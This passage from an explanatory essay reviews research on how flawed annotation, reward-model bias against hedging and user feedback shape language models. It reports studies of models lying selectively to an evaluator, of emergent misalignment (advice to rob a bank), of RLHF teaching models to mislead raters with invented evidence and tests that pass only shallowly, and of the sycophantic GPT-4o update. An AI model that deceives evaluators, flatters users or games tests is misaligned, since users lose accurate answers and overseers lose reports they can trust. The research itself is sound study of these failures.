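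Gekhman and colleagues left open whether their model had forgotten the old facts or still held them and answered wrongly. They leaned towards the second explanation, a learned habit, because the model also got worse at kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning Unknown facts about where people were born could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. But the training data also included questions about where organisations were founded, so it contained similar names and wording. The later experiments suggest that interference could explain much of the spread.

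In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer questions when they lack the facts. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a low probability.

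The two copies trained on the same questions and differed only in their training answers to the unfamiliar ones. For the first copy, these answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, half were B and half were one other letter. On familiar test questions, both copies favoured the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's moved towards B and that other letter.

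The training differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, so those answers must have caused this difference. The result also matches the averaging formula for imitation, since each copy defaulted to the mix of answers it had seen for unfamiliar questions.

In another test, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions that needed a written answer and replaced the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model learned to say this more often in response to less familiar test questions.

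Gekhman and colleagues did the same with a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. The ordinary model answered every test question and got 43 out of 100 right. Out of every 100 questions, the model that had learned to say "I don't know" declined 41, got 36 right and got 22 wrong (the figures are rounded). It gave about seven fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary model.

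Kang and colleagues also tested whether rewards can change how a model guesses. They added a fifth option for declining to answer, and gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess scored −1.75 on average. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When declining scored 0, it declined more instead. In both cases, as expected, the model shifted toward the option with the higher average score.

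For longer answers, such as biographies, a person or a model has to grade the facts, and a reward model may have as little information about an obscure person as the chatbot does. Kang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model scored biographies of unfamiliar people far too highly. They trained another on answers generated by the pretrained model it was built from. The pretrained model's answers about unfamiliar people were mostly wrong and received low grades, so the reward model learned to give such answers low scores. With this reward model, 59% of the facts in the chatbot's biographies were true, compared with 50% with the ordinary one and 47% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

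In these experiments, the answers a model was trained to give to unfamiliar questions influenced how it answered other questions about facts it lacked. Kang and colleagues didn't compare these models with one trained only on familiar questions, so the experiments don't show that training on unfamiliar questions makes a model invent answers more often. The evidence that fine-tuning on new facts damages old knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models invent answers.

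### Facts from databases, not annotators

The researchers in these four studies took the unknown facts from Wikidata or from exam and trivia questions, or invented them. The Alpaca answers came from a language model. None of the studies used facts that annotators had looked up.

This choice makes the experiments easier to control but less like annotation work. Over a third of the EntityQuestions facts were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. The share could be much lower in real demonstrations, where many prompts ask for advice, an email or a summary and need no obscure facts. An annotator might look up one date for an answer of several paragraphs, most of which the model could have written unaided. Gekhman and colleagues say their findings still need testing on long answers.

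Annotators also don't write thousands of questions from the same template. If damage spreads mainly through similar names and wording, varied demonstrations should do less harm than templated ones. But a vendor that asks specialists for hundreds of similar questions in one field might come closer to the laboratory conditions.

Gekhman and colleagues describe the experiment closest to real lookups, by Lin and colleagues (2024). It compared fine-tuning on answers that a pretrained model wrote unaided with fine-tuning on answers from a version that could retrieve documents first. The documents presumably made the second set of answers better informed, yet the model trained on those answers became less factual. The hidden-information argument would predict this result, but forgetting could also explain it. The experiment also differs from annotation work because a program rather than a person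 did the lookups.

A direct test would have annotators answer the same questions twice, first from memory and then with a browser. Researchers would use SliCK to check which of the added facts the model lacked, fine-tune one copy on each set of answers, and compare how often the two copies declined unfamiliar questions. Annotators working from memory would sometimes be wrong or say they didn't know, so researchers would have to compare only questions that the annotators got right both times. They would also need a record of what each annotator looked up.

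## What does a model learn from annotators' wrong answers?

The experiments on new facts used correct training answers, but annotators who rely on memory or work against a timer also submit wrong ones. How much harm these wrong answers do depends heavily on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### A hundred errors in a thousand answers

Suppose annotators write 1,000 demonstrations that convert old measurements into metric units. A hundred of the demonstrations convert British gallons, which are 4.546 litres each, so a 500-gallon Victorian water tank holds 2,273 litres.

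In one version of this dataset, annotators make 100 careless mistakes, such as mistyping a digit, spread evenly over the 1,000 answers. About ten are in answers to the gallon questions, and each is different. The other 90 gallon answers all fit the rule "multiply by 4.546", and no other rule fits more than one or two. By the averaging formula for imitation, a model that learned only from these answers would give the correct conversion a probability of about 90% and split the rest among many different mistakes. Its most likely answer would be correct, but it may sometimes make a mistake when it generates answers with some randomness.

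In another version, the annotators get everything else right but all use the same online converter for gallons, which assumes the smaller US gallon of 3.785 litres. All 100 gallon answers are wrong in the same way, and nothing in the data contradicts them. The model learns to multiply by 3.785, so its answer for the tank is 1,893 litres, which is 17% too low.

Both datasets have an error rate of 10%, so a reviewer who checks 20 random answers from either will find two errors on average. What a model learns depends on the share of answers to one kind of question that are wrong in the same way. If annotators used the converter for 40 of the gallon questions, the right rule would still be the most likely, but if they used it for 60, the wrong rule would be.

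Slips and tired guesses tend to differ from one annotator to the next. Annotators make the same errors when they share a source, such as the first search result, or when the lab's guideline is mistaken. A guideline that prescribed 3.785 would do more harm than the converter, because reviewers would send back the correct answers.

Checking whether annotators agree catches slips but misses patterned errors. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated how such errors can mislead researchers. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels as a human annotator might, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They then scored the network on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels.

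When the errors were random, the network did better on the true labels than on the corrupted ones, because it had not learned the mistakes. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score on the corrupted labels could overstate its real performance. If the true pattern was weak, this happened even when agreement between annotators was above the level the field considered safe. A lab runs the same risk if the people who used the converter also write the model's test questions, since the model could then get full marks on gallons by repeating their errors.

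Random errors can still harm language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reading task in which researchers replaced some training answers with answers to other questions. With 20% replaced, Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 79.0, and that of a much smaller Qwen2 model fell from 68.0 to 60.9. Another task had only two possible labels, so errors couldn't be spread across many different wrong answers. The small model's accuracy on that task fell only from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% of labels wrong, but it dropped to 57.7% at 40%, as the wrong label came close to a majority. Some results are erratic. For example, Llama-2 did much worse on the reading task with 30% wrong answers than with 40%.

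A model may also group questions in ways that nobody intended. Tülu 3, an open model, was trained on a public collection of about 940,000 prompts. About 250 of them asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers correctly rejected the premise. After training, the model also denied true claims with the same wording, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

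In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced the denials to those 250 examples. When they retrained the model with fewer of them, or added questions about real inventions, it denied fewer true facts. The examples made up less than 0.03% of the data and contained no errors, but apparently few other examples asked questions in that way. A hundred wrong gallon answers could therefore matter in a very large training set if few other examples look like them.

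### Mistaken or lying?

A model that converts British gallons at 3.785 litres may have come to hold the wrong figure as true, in which case its answer is untruthful but honest. Or it may still hold the right figure from pretraining but have learned that annotators give a different one.

*Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023) tested for this difference. The researchers fine-tuned a model to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions, but flipped the "true" and "false" labels on every question about fruit. This judge stood in for a human evaluator who makes systematic mistakes. They then trained other models on about 2,600 questions, either to imitate answers the judge accepted or, through reinforcement learning, to produce answers it would accept.

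The models learned to give false answers about fruit, and the larger ones were better at limiting their false answers to that topic. Whether fruit accounted for 25% or 75% of the training questions made little difference for GPT-3.5. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI deception, cites the trend with size as tentative evidence that more capable models might deceive selectively, for instance when they know that an evaluator holds a misconception.

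To separate lying from error, Hofstätter and colleagues changed the text that the model was reading and asked again:

| Answer if the text says apples are low in potassium | Answer if the text says they are high in potassium | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Honest |
| Low | Low | Can't tell |
| High | High | Can't tell |
| High | Low | Lying |

GPT-3.5 gave the pair of answers in the last row. A model that had only absorbed a false belief about apples wouldn't reverse its answer like this, because contradicting the text every time requires processing what it says. When a user asked GPT-3.5 whether it was sure of another false answer, it replied that apples are "definitely square".

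Hofstätter and colleagues give such cases as examples but don't count how often they occurred. The test is also often inconclusive. GPT-3.5 said that bananas were green whatever colour the text gave. In such cases, the researchers gave the model a choice that depended on the fact. It recommended a banana to an artist who wanted something yellow for a still life, which suggests that it knew the colour, but it recommended an apple for a child whose favourite colour was yellow.

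The same approach would work for gallons. A researcher could ask the model whether a British 500-gallon tank is big enough for 2,000 litres of water. If it answers yes, but gives the tank's volume as 1,893 litres when asked directly, it is contradicting correct information it has learned.

Flipped labels probably make lying unusually easy to learn, because the model can work out the right answer and reverse it. Annotators who use a bad converter give a specific wrong number, which a model can memorise instead. The experiment shows that an evaluator's mistakes can teach a model to say what it has reason to reject, but it is poor evidence of how often annotators' mistakes have this effect.

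### Wrong advice and wider misconduct

Wrong answers on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes and reported that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 unrelated questions. They counted a response as misaligned if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. A copy trained on wrong car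 advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct advice didn't show the effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, some of whom give terrible advice. Writing like one of those characters makes the wrong training answers easier to predict, but the same characters do other bad things too. Inside GPT-4o, they found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious people and was active in all the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models misbehave less.

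*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty directly with a test called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure, for example when told to sell a product, with what it says when asked neutrally. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct maths answers and 34.3 after training on wrong ones. For medical answers, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On another part, training on wrong maths answers didn't lower the score.

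A bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed a smaller drop. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training it on risky financial advice reduced its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

### How small a share is enough?

In those experiments, all the training answers were bad. Several groups have also diluted bad answers with good ones, as would happen on a real project. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and tested the models with and without a cue from the bad data, an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. These are the lowest doses at which each group reported an effect:

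| Study | Model | Bad data, and what it was mixed with | Lowest share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong medical answers, ordinary instructions | 1% | Honesty score a quarter lower than before training |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, ordinary chat | 5% | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice, correct health advice | 25% | Misaligned answers |
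| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong medical answers, ordinary instructions | 30% | Deceptive in 30.6% of test scenarios, against 25.7% without bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code, secure code | 75% | Mild misalignment |

The doses of wrong answers range from 1% to 75%, so there is no general threshold. The 1% result, from about 100 wrong answers among 10,000 ordinary ones, is the most alarming and needs the most caution. The same dose lowered Llama's honesty score by only 8%. On a separate test of deception, Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad data. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 scenarios, however, so the rise amounts to seven scenarios. Llama's rate was lower with 5% bad data than with none, and lower at 50% than at 30%, but Qwen's rose at every dose tested, up to 26.3% at 20%. The wrong answers didn't noticeably affect either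 model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding, so a lab that looked only at those scores would miss any loss of honesty.

Small rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, notes that models trained on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rates depend on the dataset, the model and the judge, and that a model can look misaligned when it has only become less capable.

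The results with a cue are much too large to dismiss this way. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then answered ordinary questions normally and did as well as before on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

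Dilution thus seems to confine the bad behaviour to contexts that resemble the bad data. We would expect this from the gallon example, since nothing in the good answers would change what a model does with gallons.

The number of bad answers may matter as well as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice with no good advice mixed in. A random 5% of the 5,900 examples (about 295) made the model at least as misaligned as the full set did, with a misalignment rate of around 45%, while 1% had little effect. The rate also depended on which examples they used. It reached 60% with the 5% they estimated to be most influential, but was 20% with another selection of the same size.

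### Deliberate errors and well-meant ones

All of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers. If the character-based explanation is right, this matters a lot, because mistakenly using the wrong number to convert gallons doesn't suggest that a person has a criminal character.

An early control experiment supports this. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data behaved normally on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o rarely did. An innocent explanation for bad answers therefore greatly reduces the effect but may not eliminate it.

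Wang and colleagues also tested errors that people had made naturally. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor answers that people had written to maths questions, and separately on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code. Some of the models produced garbled text, part of which the grader counted as misaligned. The models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they had trained on. The feature linked to dubious characters was also fairly inactive.

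This is the best available evidence on annotators' errors, and it is reassuring, because the share of bad answers was far higher than any lab would accept. But in some runs the garbling began after only five to ten training steps, so some of the coherent models may have seen little of the data. The test also measured malice, and a model can be dishonest without being malicious. In the same study, GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests scored zero for misalignment, yet it more often made up facts about events after its training data ended and confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have.

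An annotator who submits unchecked answers to meet a deadline is more like the cheating coder than a poisoner. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on such answers makes a model less truthful in general. So far, there is better support for the narrower worry that the model will repeat the annotators' mistakes on similar questions.

### Repair by later training

A little later training on good data removes most of the wider misconduct. After insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%.

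Dubiński and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat and then added the Python cue. The repaired GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, while the original model gave none. These few answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, and the standard test would have missed them.

Good data from another field corrects the original error less effectively than good data from the same field. Wang and colleagues repaired one model with health advice and another with secure code. The first stopped giving malicious answers, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the second. To correct the gallon conversions, a lab would therefore want new demonstrations about gallons, just as Murray and colleagues needed questions about real inventions. The lab would first have to find out that the gallon conversions were wrong, which is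 much easier with a record of the converter the annotators used.

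## Do raters who cannot check an answer teach models to mislead them?

Annotators can teach a model their own mistakes when they write demonstrations for it. Comparing answers creates a different problem, because annotators have to pick a winner even when they can't tell which answer is true. If they tend to pick the one that sounds more certain, a model can earn more reward by sounding certain than by being right.

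### From preferences to rewards

From its scores r for two answers, a reward model predicts how often raters will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula also works backwards. If raters prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the scores fit their choices best when

r_A − r_B = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about the Tay Bridge, one confident but false ("It collapsed in 1881, when a ship struck a pier") and one hedged but true ("I think it collapsed in 1879, but I'm not certain"). A share q of raters look up the date and choose the true answer. The rest go by impression and choose the confident answer 80% of the time. The false answer then wins 0.8 × (1 − q) of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever q is below 37.5%. If 20% of raters check, the false answer wins 64% of the comparisons and its reward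 is about 0.58 higher than the true answer's. If nobody checks, the difference is 1.39.

The damage comes from the difference in how sure the two answers sound. If they sounded equally sure, the raters who don't check would split evenly between them. With 20% of raters checking, the false answer would then win only 40% of comparisons, and the true one would lead by 0.41.

Reinforcement learning can turn raters' modest preference for a false answer into near certainty that the chatbot will give it. If the usual penalty for straying from the starting version has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by e^(0.58/β). A chatbot that started out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the false one 64% of the time if β is 1, which is as often as raters preferred it, and more than 99% of the time if β is 0.1.

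The penalty for hedging may also spread to other questions. A reward model can detect the words "I'm not certain" in any answer, but it may not have learned the dates of other bridge collapses. The penalty therefore carries over more easily than a preference for the right date.

### Confident wording hides errors

The 80% in this example is invented. To see how real raters react to confident wording, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to be cautious and uncertain, and for others to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

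| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers actually had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But that doesn't explain why the workers found the fewest errors in the assertive ones.

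The instructions asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned 60 pence for examining two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is about the same as the deadline on some of Google's rating tasks.

The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages imply about 48 cautious answers with 6 factual errors and 57 assertive answers with 14, so the true error rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

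Other workers rated the overall quality of answers using their own criteria. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may also seem more assertive because they are good. In another part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score far more than a factual error did. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for inventing an answer instead.

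Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is weak because the two companies' models differed in many other ways.

### A penalty for doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias in preference data. They searched four public datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, for expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters therefore seem to have disliked doubt without rewarding explicit claims of certainty.

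Plain statements did best, and they sound confident enough to readers. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with emphatic openings.

The bias in the datasets was much weaker than the 80% in the bridge example. Raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. If raters who don't check were no more biased than that, the true answer about the bridge would win as long as roughly one rater in ten looked up the date. But the 9% figure probably understates the bias for short factual answers, because a single "perhaps" matters little in a long text and because the figure includes the choices of any raters who did check.

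Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets, using answers to questions about capitals. Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would prefer the plain answer 99.7% of the time. Nothing in the datasets suggests a preference that strong. A hedge makes up much of a one-sentence answer, which may be why it lowered the score so much.

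Raters who can't check an answer also have a good reason to dislike hedges. When researchers asked nine chatbots to express their confidence on exam questions, answers worded with certainty were right 53% of the time and those worded with doubt 32%, so a rater who picks the confident answer is more likely to pick a correct one. But a chatbot trained on these choices learns to drop the hedge whether or not its answer is right, which makes confident wording a worse guide to accuracy.

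Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in the chatbots. The versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the versions with RLHF produced more expressions of certainty.

### Do newer reward models still do this?

Later tests suggest that the problem found in 2023 and 2024 persists in open reward models, although labs have had time to correct it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites a study that found a bias towards high-certainty answers in a reward model and in a chatbot trained directly on comparisons. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* broke down six widely used preference datasets into simple concepts, such as whether a response uses headers. Five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted about raters' choices, and one of the preferences it found was a dislike of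 uncertainty.

The most direct test is in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which examined five open reward models. Four were close to the best available, and the fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The study used questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and compared a direct answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

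When both answers were wrong, all five reward models tended to score the direct one higher. When a right answer competed with a wrong one, hedging the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In the bridge example, such an error would mean scoring the ship story above a hesitant "1879".

In another test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the reward model would favour high confidence only on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation between favouring high confidence and picking the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the oldest.

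Much of the penalty for hedging seems separate from a reward model's judgement of the answer. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

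This research doesn't trace the bias to particular raters. It also used a fixed phrase as the hedge, and commercial labs' own reward models may behave differently. But the result makes it hard to dismiss the earlier findings as a quirk of one old model.

### Training a model to convince

A bias against hedging makes a chatbot sound too sure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF causes a worse problem by making a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right.

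In the main task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes a typical reader about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

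For the passages, the researchers trained Llama 2 with two different reward models. One was a general model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The other had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, they rewarded a different model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests themselves. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per setting, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which:

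| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any setting. The evaluators were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on those written before. They were offered a bonus for accuracy, but they still didn't have enough time to read the passage.

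Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's programs became harder to read while still passing the evaluators' tests. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

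Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. The reward models saw only the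 question, the two options and the argument, and none of the story.

In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it. Training could still make the argument sound more convincing, but it could do little to improve accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

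They repaired the setting with the general reward model. Both models now saw the full story, a newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model reasoned before choosing an answer rather than afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, no better than a coin toss. (The training curves in their appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%, perhaps because early answers were often incomplete.)

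To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers hid the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and that fall was how they had defined the original problem. Changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the problem, so their claim that it was "entirely due" to the missing information is too strong. Their definition also leaves open whether the model became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same, which only human evaluators could have settled.

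Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat any of the human evaluations. They also didn't retrain a model on the programming task or with the task-specific reward model, which had the same missing information. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is now the strongest part of the original paper, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than human ratings.

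Wen and colleagues stood by their conclusion in a reply included in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed supervision, but had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters can't check a long article in limited time. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do it.

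Their point about raters is fair, since a reward model without the story is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who doesn't read it. Hiding the story from the model that has to answer is much harder to defend, because a chatbot can normally read a text that the user supplies. The original paper also called its method a standard pipeline and didn't mention the shortened stories.

The experiment is still informative about cases where neither the chatbot nor the rater can find the answer. If the chatbot doesn't know an obscure engineer's birth year and the rater doesn't look it up, training can improve only how the answer is presented. On questions the chatbot can answer, the repaired experiment suggests that even an imperfect reward model can push it towards correct answers.

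### Paid ratings and users' clicks

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but because of feedback from users rather than annotators.

The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In early May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

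An added reward can favor agreeing with a user's mistake even if the raters behind the main reward model did their work perfectly. In a hypothetical example, a user mistakenly writes that the Tay Bridge fell in 1881. The main reward model scores a polite correction 0.4 higher than an answer that agrees, while a model trained on clicks scores the agreeing answer 1.0 higher. If the lab adds the click score to the main score with weight w, the agreeing answer gets the higher total score when w exceeds 0.4.

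A paid rater has guidelines, at least a few minutes for the task and a reviewer who may send the work back. Nobody asks users to check answers, and those who rate them may not be typical. Users also judge answers about their own opinions and plans, and they like being agreed with, whereas a rater has little reason to care whether a stranger was right. But users sometimes have better information. A programmer who has just run the chatbot's code knows whether it works, while a rater may only have read it.

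Besides collecting clicks, companies ask users to choose between two answers and use the choices to train the next reward model, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Users make the same kind of comparison as annotators, but without the guidelines. The general reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was also trained on users' votes, so even that study provides little evidence about paid raters in particular.

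The two groups can also want different things. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method to identify which features of an answer predict people's choices. They found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two research datasets disliked them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

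Relying on paid raters wouldn't guarantee a reward model that resists flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that their five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. This bias was harder to fix than the penalty for hedging, because removing the direction associated with agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

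## What does a model pick up when annotators submit AI-written text?

Labs pay annotators to supply knowledge and judgement that a model doesn't have. Some annotators secretly submit a chatbot's answer instead, though nobody knows how many. What the model learns from such an answer depends on which chatbot wrote it and how much the annotator added.

### Whose facts are in the answer?

Suppose an annotator writing training examples for ChatGPT has to give the birth year of a minor Victorian engineer. The model being trained can narrow the year to the 1840s but no further. If the annotator asks ChatGPT and pastes its reply, the text will contain almost no information that the model lacks.

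Training on this text also changes very little. If the pasted answers follow the model's own probabilities P, then a model with probabilities Q has an average loss of

−Σ P(x) log Q(x)

This is lowest when Q equals P, so on average training doesn't change the model. Pasting therefore makes the model neither more nor less likely to invent birth years.

A pasted answer can even be more honest than a researched one. If ChatGPT replies that the engineer was born in the 1840s but it can't give the year, the reply matches the information the model has. But an annotator who expects the reviewer to want a year may keep asking until ChatGPT gives one.

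The gap returns if the chatbot searches the web, because its answer then contains facts from pages that the model in training can't access. It also returns if the annotator generates several answers and submits the one whose year matches a biographical dictionary, because the choice of year then comes from the dictionary even though ChatGPT wrote every word. The chatbot that annotators can use is also often an older release than the model in training, so the two may not have learned exactly the same facts.

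A chatbot from another company brings its own facts and its own gaps. Goldberg made this point about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. An open model trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models, he argued, probably knows different facts from the model it copies. Four things can happen:

| | The model in training knows the answer | The model in training doesn't know it |
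|---|---|---|
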